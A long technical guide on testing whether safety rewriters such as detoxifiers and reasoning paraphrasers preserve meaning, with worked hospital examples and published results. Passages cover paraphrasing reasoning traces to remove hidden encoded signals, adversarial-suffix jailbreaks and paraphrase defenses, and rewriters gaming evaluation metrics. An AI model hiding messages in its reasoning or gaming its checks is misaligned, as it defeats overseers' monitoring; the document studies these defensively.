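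One reply is to estimate the largest effect a hidden signal could have. If paraphrasing destroys at least a fifth of any signal's effect, the whole effect is at most five times the observed gap. In Anthropic's experiment that is about 7 points, which is small compared with the 50 points or more that reasoning adds. The estimate assumes that a signal's benefit shrinks in proportion to the amount destroyed. It also applies only to signals in the wording, because a faithful paraphrase would preserve any signal in the meaning, such as the choice of which facts to include.

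People who want to measure drift can often avoid the ambiguity by running the test on texts that contain no hidden signal, as Anwar and colleagues did with their 2,000 summaries. Any loss must then come from changed content or unfamiliar style. The hospital's rewriter already works on such texts, since nurses don't hide codes in their messages.

When a signal may be present, a second reader helps. Anwar and colleagues compare a reader who may know the code with a similar one who doesn't:

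gap = I(text, for the reader who may know the code) − I(text, for the other reader)

Damaging the content should lower both terms by about the same amount, while removing a signal lowers only the first. If both readers do worse after the paraphrase, the team should suspect drift and run a claim check to find out what changed.

### When the reader needs the hesitation

A paraphrase can preserve a text's content and still make a reader less accurate. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) stopped nine open models partway through problems that all nine could solve, edited the reasoning so far, and let each model continue eight times. The edits included false statements, random characters and paraphrases. The models usually recovered, but paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in correct answers. The researchers had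 compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand and reported that paraphrasing preserves the content.

In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the reasoning so far, with phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", compared with only about 7% in the paraphrased parts. The models kept the more confident tone when they continued. Seven of the nine models also wrote less than before, by 22% to 62%, although the other two wrote far more. On logic problems, the share that the models usually got right rose by 3 percentage points when the word "Wait" was added after an early paraphrase.

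This would count as drift under a specification that requires a paraphrase to keep the original's hedges. The functional test revealed a loss that the manual comparison had not counted as a change in content.

The change of tone probably made the models do worse without their recognizing that the text had been edited. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that someone might have altered their reasoning. In one test, a paraphrase replaced the first half of the trace in half the cases, and the models' accuracy at telling which traces had been changed was close to guessing and sometimes worse. In another, the models were told that one step was a paraphrase and asked which one, and they were right only a few percent of the time.

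Sheffield and colleagues describe a stricter standard called paraphrase invariance, which requires a model's behavior and performance to stay similar even when a paraphraser rewrites its reasoning after every step or every few steps. They think it is unclear how far current models meet this standard. They also note that running a model with frequent paraphrasing takes much more compute, because the model can no longer reuse its earlier computations.

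### Paraphrasing a user's request

Paraphrasing can also protect a model against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make it ignore its safety rules. Some attackers add a string of odd characters to a harmful request and use a program to adjust the string until the model complies. Paraphrasing the request breaks up the string. Jain and colleagues tested this defense in 2023 and found that it stopped most attacks of this kind but lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests.

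The share of attacks it stops is no measure of preserved meaning. A paraphraser that turned every prompt into a question about the weather would stop them all. The cost in meaning appears when the same model answers harmless requests with known answers:

cost = accuracy on the original requests − accuracy on the paraphrased requests

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of 400 questions that a model had reworded, though the paper doesn't test jailbreak defenses. The model had been told to preserve every number, yet the numbers differed in 13 questions (3.25%). If every one of those changes led to a wrong answer, a model that solves 90% of the original questions would lose about 3 percentage points of accuracy.

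Some changes raise accuracy instead. In the audit's example, someone has five pen pals and stops writing to two, but the paraphrase refers to "the remaining 3", which does part of the arithmetic for the reader. In a functional test, gains like this can hide losses on other questions, which is another reason to count changes in both directions.

A simple program can catch many altered numbers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) accepts a paraphrased question only if it contains exactly the same numbers as the original, and otherwise asks for another paraphrase. The check takes almost no compute, but it would miss a change from "6 pm" to "6 am" or from "40 units" to "40 ml". For the hospital's messages, it should compare each number with its unit or its "am" or "pm".

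### Drift that a functional test misses

A functional test can only detect changes that affect the chosen task. If the hospital asks colleagues how large the dangerous dose was, readers of rewrite B will answer "40 units" and the test won't detect the wrong time. In a more extreme example, Anwar and colleagues made the words of some reasoning traces unreadable but left the numbers intact. Models could still use the traces to answer math and science questions about as well as before, but they became much worse at noticing remarks in the traces showing that the model knew it was being tested.

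Anwar and colleagues recommend several tasks, each based on a specific danger. For the hospital, that means at least one decision for every required claim, chosen so that the right answer changes if the claim does. Asking about noon and 7 pm tests the time limit. Asking what dose to avoid at 7 pm tests the warning about 40 units, which doesn't affect the first two decisions. A test that ended at noon would miss a lost dose because the harm would come later.

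Readers also fill gaps by guessing. If the rewriter drops the word "units", an experienced nurse will supply it from habit and make the right decision, but a new colleague might not. A strong model may likewise solve a math problem no matter how badly the trace it was given is damaged. Testing a group that sees no text reveals this problem. If that group gets 95% of the answers right, the text can add at most 5 percentage points. The team then needs harder questions or less knowledgeable readers, and should let them answer "not stated".

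Repetition within a text can also hide an error. The loan summary that turned annual expenses into monthly ones still reported, a few lines later, that yearly income exceeded costs by $9,658. A careful reader could work out the right figure from that and make the same decision as before. Someone who copied only the monthly figure into another form would pass on the error.

A functional test can miss rare errors. If the rewriter changes a time in one message out of a thousand, a random sample of 500 messages has about a 61% chance of containing no such error. The test can help a team choose between paraphrasers and set their strength, but a live system still needs a claim check on every message.

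## Testing the measure on planted changes

Any check that runs on every message will miss some errors and flag some correct rewrites. A team needs to know how often each kind of mistake happens on its own texts before relying on the check. The most direct way to find out is to put known errors into outputs and count how many the check catches.

The idea dates back at least to *GO FIGURE* (2020), which listed conditions for measures of accuracy in summaries, including that scores should track the level of error across subjects and types of error. The most useful types for safety transformations are insertion, deletion and substitution, which come from Devaraj and colleagues. They also graded each change by severity: 0 for a trivial change, 1 for a real change that keeps the main idea, and 2 for one that loses it.

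### Building the test set

For the hospital's rewriter, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of real messages, and add extra ones with doses, times, negations and hedges.
2. Write several outputs for each message, some heavily reworded and some barely changed.
3. Plant exactly one error in each output that is meant to be wrong, and record its type and severity.
4. Have at least two people, who don't know which outputs are wrong, compare each one with its source. Drop or repair any output whose label they dispute.
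5. Run the measure. Report its recall for each type of error and its false alarm rate on the faithful outputs.

The most revealing outputs are heavy but faithful rewrites and light but wrong ones. But if the test set contained only these, a program that flagged whichever outputs had changed the fewest words would get a perfect score. The team should therefore fill all four cells, as Frias did:

| | Faithful | Wrong time |
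|---|---|---|
| Light edit | "Don't give that man insulin again before 6 pm, 40 units nearly killed him." | "Don't give that man insulin again before 6 am, 40 units nearly killed him." |
| Heavy edit | "Please wait until 6 pm to give him insulin again. A 40-unit dose almost killed him." | "Please wait until 6 am to give him insulin again. A 40-unit dose almost killed him." |

A language model can write most of the errors if its instructions are narrow. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* uses a separate prompt for each of five error types, such as a wrong entity or a wrong circumstance. To plant an error about what happened, the model must first identify the sentence's subject, predicate and object, then change the predicate or object so that it conflicts with the source. *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability*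 (2025) has a model add a chosen number of errors to one summary, which is useful for testing whether scores fall as damage increases. One error per output is better for testing detection, because when the measure flags an output with three errors, it is unclear which error triggered the flag.

Deletions are hard to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes to test model judges that compare AI-written notes with the transcript of a consultation. Each pair has a correct note and a copy with one error. In 126 cases they tried to remove every trace of a fact, but a panel of models from different families accepted only 71 of the edited notes. Most of the rejected notes still contained the fact somewhere or no longer read naturally. Without the panel's check, a judge that correctly found the fact would have been marked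 down.

Texts assumed to be correct need the same scrutiny. Fox and colleagues considered using clinicians' notes as their standard, but an audit found that all 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript, with an average of seven to eleven per note.

Severity needs written definitions. In the same study, two models graded the importance of details without definitions, and their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models with a written rubric reached 0.66, although the models and details differed between the trials. The hospital can use the definitions in its specification.

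Results for each type of error matter more than the total. A measure that catches 245 of 250 wrong names, doses and negations but only 25 of 50 wrong times has an overall recall of 90%, yet it would miss half of all errors like rewrite B. Recall is also quite uncertain when there are few errors of a type. If a measure catches 45 of 50, its true recall for that type probably lies between 79% and 96%.

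### Why a high correlation isn't enough

Researchers usually validate a measure by correlating its scores with people's ratings. A measure can have a very high correlation and still miss every dangerous error. Suppose a rewriter produces 100 outputs, of which 49 are correct, 49 are garbled and two give the wrong time. People rate the correct outputs 5 and all the others 1. The measure scores the garbled outputs 1 and all the others 5, including the two with the wrong time. Its correlation with the ratings is 0.96, but its recall for wrong times is zero.

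If the hospital buys a better rewriter that never garbles a message, the measure gives every output a 5. The scores then no longer correlate with the ratings, even though only the mix of outputs has changed.

Lai and colleagues observed a milder version of this with eight systems that made sentences more formal or less formal. The correlation between measures of content and human ratings fell when they compared only the systems people rated best, but stayed stable when they compared only the worst. The mix also explains why BERTScore agreed well with human judgments on older system outputs but hardly at all on the planted errors of Pauli and colleagues.

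Ranking whole systems is also much easier than judging single outputs, because averaging hides individual mistakes. In Lai and colleagues' study, the best automatic measure of style had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.97 on the eight systems' average scores, but 0.42 on single sentences. The two figures use different kinds of correlation, so they aren't strictly comparable. A team choosing between two rewriters can use the system-level correlation, but it is weak evidence that a measure would stop rewrite B.

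### Results of published tests

Fox and colleagues first tested eight simple designs of model judge. They used 112 correct notes and altered versions of them, 293 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered statement. The judges scored notes with added or altered content below the correct original in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was only 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

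In live use, a judge must assess one note at a time, with no correct version to compare it with. The table shows results on that task for two of the eight designs and for two methods that list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note.

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10, average of eight calls | 8.3% | 6.5% |
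| Yes or no, eight calls | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate check of each fact, flagging any missing critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes-or-no judge has the highest recall but is the least useful, because it flags almost a third of perfect notes. Listing the facts helps because the judge can check whether each one is present instead of having to work out what is missing. Even so, the best usable method missed more than 60% of the omissions. The eight simple designs all used one family of models without reasoning. A judge from a second family caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, but it was also far better at detecting additions and alterations.

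*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same gap in a different task, in which models corrected answer keys (lists of all the acceptable answers to a question). Two smaller models removed 71% and 86% of the planted wrong answers but restored only 10% and 15% of the deleted right ones. A larger model restored 38%, but it also added an average of more than five answers to keys that had nothing missing.

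Other tests focus on false alarms. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that should preserve their accuracy, and compared the scores of six measures before and after. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on paraphrased legal summaries. MiniCheck's barely changed in most cases, but it had trouble with logically equivalent negations. A hospital's rewriter makes this kind of change all the time, such as turning "don't give insulin before 6 pm" into "wait until 6 pm". However, only an automatic entailment check confirmed that the rewrites kept the summaries accurate, so some of the lower scores may reflect real errors.

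Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, compared such harmless edits with corrections people had made to faulty summaries. QuestEval's scores did not rise meaningfully after the corrections. For most of the other measures, adding a random accurate sentence from the source raised a faulty summary's score about as much as correcting it did, or more. A prompted GPT-4o-mini was the most reliable of the six measures.

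A good test set shows both when a measure misses real errors and when it rejects harmless paraphrases. *MemWM* (2026) describes one for models that predict what happens next in text games and on a shopping site. Predictions with wrong objects, prices or identifiers still had a word F1 of about 0.93. Requiring an exact match would have caught all of these errors, but it also rejected every harmless paraphrase.

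### Precision when drift is rare

A test set often contains about as many wrong outputs as right ones, but most outputs may be right in live use. Suppose the hospital's rewriter handles 10,000 messages and changes the meaning of 200, and the measure has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Faithful | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
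| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are correct, a precision of 27%. On a test set with equal numbers of wrong and faithful outputs, the same measure would have a precision of 95%. A team should therefore take recall and the false alarm rate from its test set but calculate precision using the rate of drift it expects in live use.

The measure is still worth having because about 0.2% of the outputs it doesn't flag have drift, compared with 2% of all outputs. But 20 altered messages still reach colleagues.

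### Setting a threshold from the costs

Most measures give a score, and the team chooses the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. Flagging more outputs catches more errors and raises more false alarms. The best choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs:

total cost = missed errors × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

Under the hospital's specification, the system delivers the original message when it flags a rewrite. A false alarm therefore means a colleague reads an insult, while a miss may lead to a wrong dose. The table shows the results of three possible thresholds on the 10,000 messages, with harm measured in units of one false alarm.

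| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 50 | Cost if a miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags few outputs | 70% | 1% | 60 | 98 | 398 | 3,098 | 30,098 |
| Flags more | 90% | 5% | 20 | 490 | 590 | 1,490 | 10,490 |
| Flags many | 97% | 20% | 6 | 1,960 | 1,990 | 2,260 | 4,960 |

The first threshold does the least total harm if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the second if it is 50 times as bad, and the third if it is 500 times as bad. People find it hard to put a number on how bad a wrong dose is, so it may be easier to ask how many extra false alarms they would accept to prevent one miss. Moving from the second threshold to the third prevents 14 misses and adds 1,470 false alarms, or 105 for each miss prevented. The hospital should make that move if it would accept 105 more delivered insults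 to stop one altered warning.

Some measures give a probability p that the output has drifted. Flagging is then worthwhile when the expected cost of letting the output through exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

This is the same as flagging whenever p is greater than F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate for live messages. A model that learned them from a test set in which half the outputs were wrong will give probabilities that are much too high.

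A threshold on an average can miss omissions that the individual verdicts reveal. In one of Fox and colleagues' methods, correct notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. The difference was small because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the percentage. A threshold on coverage that flagged 2.1% of correct notes caught 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same number of false alarms.

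### Estimating how often drift really happens

The share of flagged outputs is a poor estimate of the share with drift. In the example, the measure flags 6.7% of messages, while only 2% have drifted. Let q be the flagged share, R the recall, A the false alarm rate and d the true share of drift. Flags come from both drifted and faithful outputs:

q = d × R + (1 − d) × A

Solving for d gives:

d = (q − A) / (R − A) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

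The correction recovers the true 2%, but it is sensitive to the false alarm rate when drift is rare. The same 670 flags would imply that 3.1% of messages had drifted if the real false alarm rate were 4%, and 0.8% if it were 6%. A test on 500 faithful outputs measures a 5% false alarm rate with a standard error of about one percentage point, so even a test that size can't reliably distinguish 3.1% drift from 0.8%.

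The team's estimate also depends on recall. If the measure catches 90% of planted errors but only 60% of the rewriter's own, the true share of drift is 0.017/0.55, or 3.1%, rather than the estimated 2%.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors tend to be clean and isolated, which can make them easier to catch. The best of Fox and colleagues' eight simple judges ranked the wrong text below the correct one in 94% of pairs with a planted addition or alteration. On medical texts with errors labeled by physicians, the same judge's rate was 83%. The medical texts had no transcripts to check against, so the difference in errors may not explain the whole gap.

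They also ran the two fact-listing methods on 261 real notes from commercial products, 87 of which contained an omission verified by a separate review. Recall was higher than on the test notes, rising from 24.6% to 51.7% for the separate checks and from 36.9% to 85.1% for the single prompt. But the false alarm rates rose to 22.4% and 44.2%, far too high for regular use. Real notes leave out many small things, whereas the test notes lacked only one. Some of the false alarms were probably real omissions that the review had missed. After the researchers reset the threshold for the single prompt on these notes, it caught 32.2% of the omissions with a false alarm rate of 5.2%.

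A team should therefore set its threshold using ordinary outputs from its own system that people have checked, and use planted errors mainly to find which types the measure misses. It can also make the planted errors more realistic by copying the system's past mistakes, since a system can make errors that a tester would not think of. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) describes a medical simplification that changed pneumonia to a urinary tract infection but kept the rest of the sentence fluent and accurate.

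Ramprasad and Wallace suggest a way to find errors that are too easy to detect. They trained a small classifier to predict people's verdicts from superficial features such as word overlap, then sorted the summaries by how well it did. Every measure they tested did worse on the summaries that the classifier got confidently wrong. If a program can pick out the wrong outputs in a hospital's test set using only length and word overlap, the test set needs harder examples.

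### When one model family writes and judges the errors

A model that plants errors may produce kinds that a related model detects easily. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) show how much the choice of model can matter. They had three open models alter correct texts at six levels of severity, from harmless paraphrase to severe invention, and ranked common measures by how closely their scores followed the severity. For answers to questions, the correlation between this ranking and one based on human ratings was often above 0.9. For news summaries, it was 0.83 when Qwen 3 30B wrote the altered texts and 0.04 when Llama 3.3 70B did, though both had examples to follow. A team using Llama's summaries could easily have picked the wrong measure.

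None of the measures in that study was a prompted language model. Eigler and colleagues consider the problem most serious when the same model writes the errors and judges them. A hospital that uses a GPT model as its judge should have another company's model plant most of the errors and a nurse write some by hand. Reporting recall separately for each writer shows whether the judge catches a larger share of the model's errors than of the nurse's.

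### When the measure becomes a training target

A measure loses much of its value once a system learns to score well on it. Devaraj and colleagues note that many text simplifiers use a similarity score as a reward during training or to choose among outputs. Because the scores they tested hardly responded to substitutions, such training does little to prevent a system from changing "6 pm" to "6 am".

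Systems can also raise their scores without improving anything. Ramprasad and Wallace added empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries, and the scores of several trained measures rose by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as after a real correction. In one example, which they selected because it was striking, AlignScore's rating of a sentence about a game console rose from 0.33 to 0.76 when they added a statement that the summary agreed with the document. The scores from prompted GPT-4o-mini barely changed when such phrases were added. A rewriter trained to score well on one of the weaker measures could learn a trick like this without anyone intending it.

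Training a rewriter against the measure can make the measure's results misleading, even if the rewriter learns no tricks to fool it. Suppose the hospital in the 10,000-message example trains its rewriter against the measure until the rewriter no longer makes the 180 errors that the measure catches. The other 20 remain. The measure still catches 90% of the old planted errors, but its recall on the rewriter's own errors is now zero. It flags about 5% of messages, all false alarms, so the correction formula gives a drift rate of roughly zero, even though one message in 500 is still wrong. Telling the rewriter to try again until its output passes the check has a similar effect, because the errors that get through are the ones the check misses.

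Tuning the measure can also overfit it to the examples used for tuning. Fox and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrites a judge's prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One new prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 others the program had not used. The drop is small enough to be chance.

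The hospital should keep part of its test set away from anyone who trains the rewriter or adjusts the judge, and use different measures for training and checking. After each round of training, it should have people look for new kinds of error in the rewriter's outputs and plant those in the next test set.

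## Checking a rewriter that removes abuse or danger

Detoxification has more published measurements than any other kind of safety rewriting, many of them from TextDetox, a competition in rewriting toxic posts. A hospital could copy TextDetox's scoring method in an afternoon, but a high score wouldn't show that the hospital's rewritten messages kept their warnings.

### How TextDetox scores a rewrite

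For the 2025 edition, Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, describe a test set of 600 toxic sentences in each of 15 languages. Each sentence comes with a rewrite by a person. A program gives every output three scores from 0 to 1:

- Non-toxicity comes from a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. An output that looks more toxic than the source gets 0, and one that looks less toxic than the human rewrite gets 1.
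- Content preservation is a weighted average of two embedding similarities, one between output and source and one between output and human rewrite.
- Fluency comes from XCOMET-lite, a model built to grade translations, which reads the source, the output and the human rewrite together.

The program multiplies the three scores for each output and averages the products:

J = average of (non-toxicity × content × fluency)

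Multiplying the scores is meant to stop a system from getting a high joint score by doing well on one quality alone. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) shows this working with an earlier version of the scores. In English, unchanged copies of the toxic posts scored higher than human rewrites on similarity (0.999 versus 0.820) but much lower on the joint score (0.061 versus 0.711).

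The 2025 version is less strict. In Amharic, a system that returned every post unchanged would beat GPT-4, with a joint score of 0.461 against 0.412. The classifier gave the unchanged posts an average non-toxicity of 0.73.

### How the product can hide a lost claim

TextDetox's website says that the similarity score "Ensures no content is lost". The nurse's message shows why it can't. Suppose the program compares each output only with the source and gives these scores:

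| Output | Non-toxicity | Content | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite A | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Rewrite B (6 am) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| "Don't give that man insulin again before 6 pm." | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

The output with the wrong time and the one without the dose both beat the correct rewrite.

Adding a human rewrite to the comparison helps only if its wording happens to be close to the correct output's. Suppose the content score gives similarity to the source a weight of 0.4 and similarity to the human rewrite a weight of 0.6. If the person wrote rewrite A, the correct output, it scores 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.94. Rewrite B, with a similarity of perhaps 0.84 to A, scores lower, at 0.89. But if the person only replaced "idiot" with "man", rewrite B differs from the human version by one word and scores about 0.98, while rewrite A scores about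 0.86.

Multiplying the scores also lets a gain in one quality offset a loss in another. In the English results for 2025, one team scored 0.964 for non-toxicity and 0.825 for content, and another scored 0.920 and 0.872. Their joint scores were nearly the same, at 0.724 and 0.727. A hospital would want to know which rewriter loses more content, and it couldn't tell from the joint score.

### Automatic scores and model judges in 2025

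The 2024 edition of TextDetox used both automatic and manual evaluation, according to PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024*. In 2025 the organizers produced a second ranking with model judges. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, and another to decide which of two texts is more toxic. No model they tried correlated above 0.35 with human fluency ratings, so the second ranking reuses XCOMET-lite's fluency scores.

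The table shows averages over the nine languages that had training data, with each system's rank among 20.

| System | Automatic score | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| GemDetox, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model | 0.685 (1st) | 0.798 (2nd) |
| MetaDetox, which picks the best of several rewrites | 0.685 (2nd) | 0.812 (1st) |
| sky.Duan, which combines two models | 0.676 (3rd) | 0.765 (9th) |
| GPT-4o-mini with three examples | 0.636 (11th) | 0.768 (tied 4th) |
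| o3-mini with a basic prompt | 0.562 (16th) | 0.676 (16th) |
| Unchanged copy | 0.475 (20th) | 0.432 (20th) |
| Human rewrites | 0.854 | 0.822 |

The two rankings mostly agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 calculated from the published averages. Some of that agreement is expected, because both rankings use the same fluency scores and both make it easy to spot the systems that copy the source or only delete words.

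In English alone, the rank correlation falls to about 0.69. OpenAI's o3-mini ranked 12th in the automatic ranking but tied for first in the judge's. Its content score was 0.768 from the embeddings and 0.995 from the judge, probably because o3-mini rewords heavily, which lowers embedding similarity even when the meaning is preserved.

However, the judge's score of 0.995 is weak evidence that nothing was lost. The judge was prompted to decide whether two texts "mean the same or not", without being told which changes are allowed, and it gave 18 of the 20 English systems at least 0.92. A judge this lenient can tell a crude system from a good one, but it can't rank good systems by how many mistakes they make.

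The comparison with human rewrites is also less informative than it looks, because the scoring rules in the automatic ranking favor them. They automatically get 1 for non-toxicity, and part of their content score comes from comparing them with themselves. No team beat them in that ranking, but the judges preferred at least one system to the human rewrites in English, Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew.

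The most puzzling scores are for Hebrew, where the human rewrites got 0.848 for content from the embeddings but only 0.58 from the judge. Either the writers often changed the meaning, or the judge scores Hebrew inaccurately. The organizers trained and tested the judge on human ratings from the nine older languages, so its accuracy in Hebrew and the five other new languages is unknown.

### Which measures agree with people

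In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) compared measures with human ratings in nine languages. They used the outputs of 20 systems from the 2024 competition for 100 toxic sentences per language. Native speakers had given a yes-or-no judgment on whether each output kept the meaning.

The researchers calculated rank correlations separately for each language. The second column below shows whether the weighted similarity score or one of six prompted judges, including GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3, agreed best with people on content. The third shows whether a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was at or near the top. The last shows whether people's overall judgments agreed better with the full product of three scores or with a shorter joint score that leaves out similarity and uses XCOMET-lite for both content and fluency.

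| Language | Content: similarity or prompted judge | Fine-tuned judge near the top | Best joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Similarity | Yes | Three scores |
| Arabic | Similarity | Yes | Three scores |
| Chinese | Similarity | Yes | Two scores |
| English | Prompted judge | Yes | Two scores |
| German | Similarity | Yes | Three scores |
| Hindi | Similarity | Yes | Three scores |
| Russian | Prompted judge | Yes | Three scores |
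| Spanish | Prompted judge | No | Two scores |
| Ukrainian | Similarity | No | Two scores |

The joint score from the 2024 competition, which measured fluency by counting character sequences shared with the human rewrite, had the lowest correlation in every language.

Similarity did surprisingly well here, given how badly it did on the errors that Pauli and colleagues planted. Access to a human rewrite doesn't explain this, because in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi, the plain similarity between source and output matched human ratings even more closely than the weighted score did. Protasov and colleagues suspect that the raters favored outputs that stayed close to the original wording. The mix of outputs probably matters too, since it includes those of weak systems. Protasov and colleagues recommend XCOMET models for scoring content because these were more consistent across languages.

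As in the tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, the best measure varies by language. The study is poor evidence that measuring similarity would reveal a wrong time, because the meaning of a social media post seldom depends on one number.

How well a similarity measure agrees with people depends on the system being scored. In *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) had 10 to 12 people label each output of 14 systems from an older competition to detoxify Russian posts. For single sentences, similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.251 with people's content ratings. The correlation was higher for a system that swapped individual toxic words and lower for systems that paraphrased.

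| Rewrites | Automatic joint score | Human joint score |
|---|---|---|
| System trained on sentences that scored highest | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Best system according to people | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Human rewrites | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Unchanged copy | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The team in the first row had added artificial sentences to its training data, choosing the ones that the automatic measures rated highest. Its outputs scored 0.94 for similarity and ranked first in the automatic evaluation, but people found the meaning intact in only 13% of them, and they ranked last in the human evaluation.

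The human joint score is also easier to interpret than the automatic one. Each of its three parts is 0 or 1, so the product is 1 only when a rewrite is clean, faithful and fluent. A score of 0.63 means that 63% of the rewrites passed all three checks. A hospital can use the same formula if its checks give yes-or-no answers.

### Clean but empty

A rewriter can remove abuse by removing most of the message. *Text Detoxification* includes a prompt that gives a language model five example rewrites to imitate. In one, the source text accuses the Catholic church of welcoming unrepentant serial rapists more readily than married gay people. The rewrite, "The church is full of unrighteous people", drops that accusation and adds a new insult to the church's members.

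Refusals are the extreme case. Given that prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused to rewrite 213 of 671 posts. The paper counts refusals as failures of detoxification but leaves them out of the average similarity, which was 58.6 out of 100. Counting each refusal as 0 would lower the average to 40. A team should always report the share of refusals and include them when it calculates coverage.

Careful human rewriters lose content too, though less often. The TextDetox organizers had a model check 600 French rewrites by a linguist, and it flagged 3.3% for not fully preserving the content. It flagged another 24.3% for losing emotional intensity, which matters only if the specification requires preserving that intensity.

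### Polite but still hateful

A rewriter can also fail in the opposite way, by removing the rude words but keeping the hateful message. In *Same Same but Different*, Phan, Boyce and colleagues (2025) present SAFE-TD, an evaluation method in which language models play three roles to assess each rewrite from different perspectives. In a preliminary analysis, they distinguish four types of outcome, including implicit hate speech, which looks neutral but keeps its harmful meaning. They call this type a critical risk.

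Suppose a hospital employee writes that people from a certain country are "too damn stupid to be nurses", and the rewriter produces "People from that country are not suited to nursing." The output is fluent and close to the source, and a classifier that relies on rude words will label it non-toxic, so all three TextDetox scores could be high. A claim check wouldn't help either, because the output repeats the claim accurately, and the rewriter's mistake was to repeat it at all.

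The training data contain borderline cases of the same kind. *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) quotes a German post that uses a racial slur to say there isn't a single Black person in sight. The human rewrite replaces the slur with a neutral word and keeps the rest. Whether the result is harmless depends on whether the writer was pleased that no Black people were around.

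Existing tests are unlikely to show how common this failure is. Logacheva and colleagues told their raters to accept covert aggression and sarcasm as non-toxic, so even the human scores do not reflect it. TextDetox also excluded many likely cases by using only posts with some neutral content. For the French data, a model filtered out about half of the most toxic sentences. For Japanese, the annotator considered 3,488 sentences and rewrote only 600, mostly because the others were toxic throughout.

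A hospital needs such posts in its test set, with "do not rewrite" as the correct answer. It should also ask the judge whether the output still threatens someone or implies that a person or group is inferior. If so, the original should go to staff, as the specification already requires for threats.

### Similarity as part of the reward

Two recent systems fall on different sides of this trade-off. DetoxLLM was trained on rewrites by ChatGPT, which tends to rephrase entire sentences. GEM, the system in *Text Detoxification*, was trained first on a small set of human rewrites and then on toxic posts, with a reward for clean outputs that resemble the source. The table gives scores out of 100 on two sets of posts, using the version of GEM built on Llama 3.1 8B.

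| Test set | Rewrites | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluency | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | 95.4 | 59.2 | 97.6 | 54.7 |
| ParaDetox | GEM | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |
| ParaDetox | Human | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |
| DetoxLLM's own data | DetoxLLM | 95.0 | 49.4 | 98.4 | 46.1 |
| DetoxLLM's own data | GEM | 71.0 | 83.3 | 88.3 | 51.3 |

On ParaDetox, a set of English posts like those GEM had trained on, GEM's rewrites are as clean as DetoxLLM's and much closer to the source. On DetoxLLM's data, GEM still has the higher joint score, but it leaves 29% of the posts toxic, compared with 5% for DetoxLLM. A service for children might reasonably prefer DetoxLLM despite its lower joint score.

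Better prompts can produce the same kind of trade-off. El Attar and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini a list of the toxic words found in each post. Average similarity over 15 languages rose from 0.74 to 0.85, and the joint score rose from 0.33 to 0.41 even though non-toxicity fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

GEM's higher similarity doesn't prove that it preserves more meaning, because its training rewarded similarity directly:

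reward = λ × non-toxicity + similarity to the source

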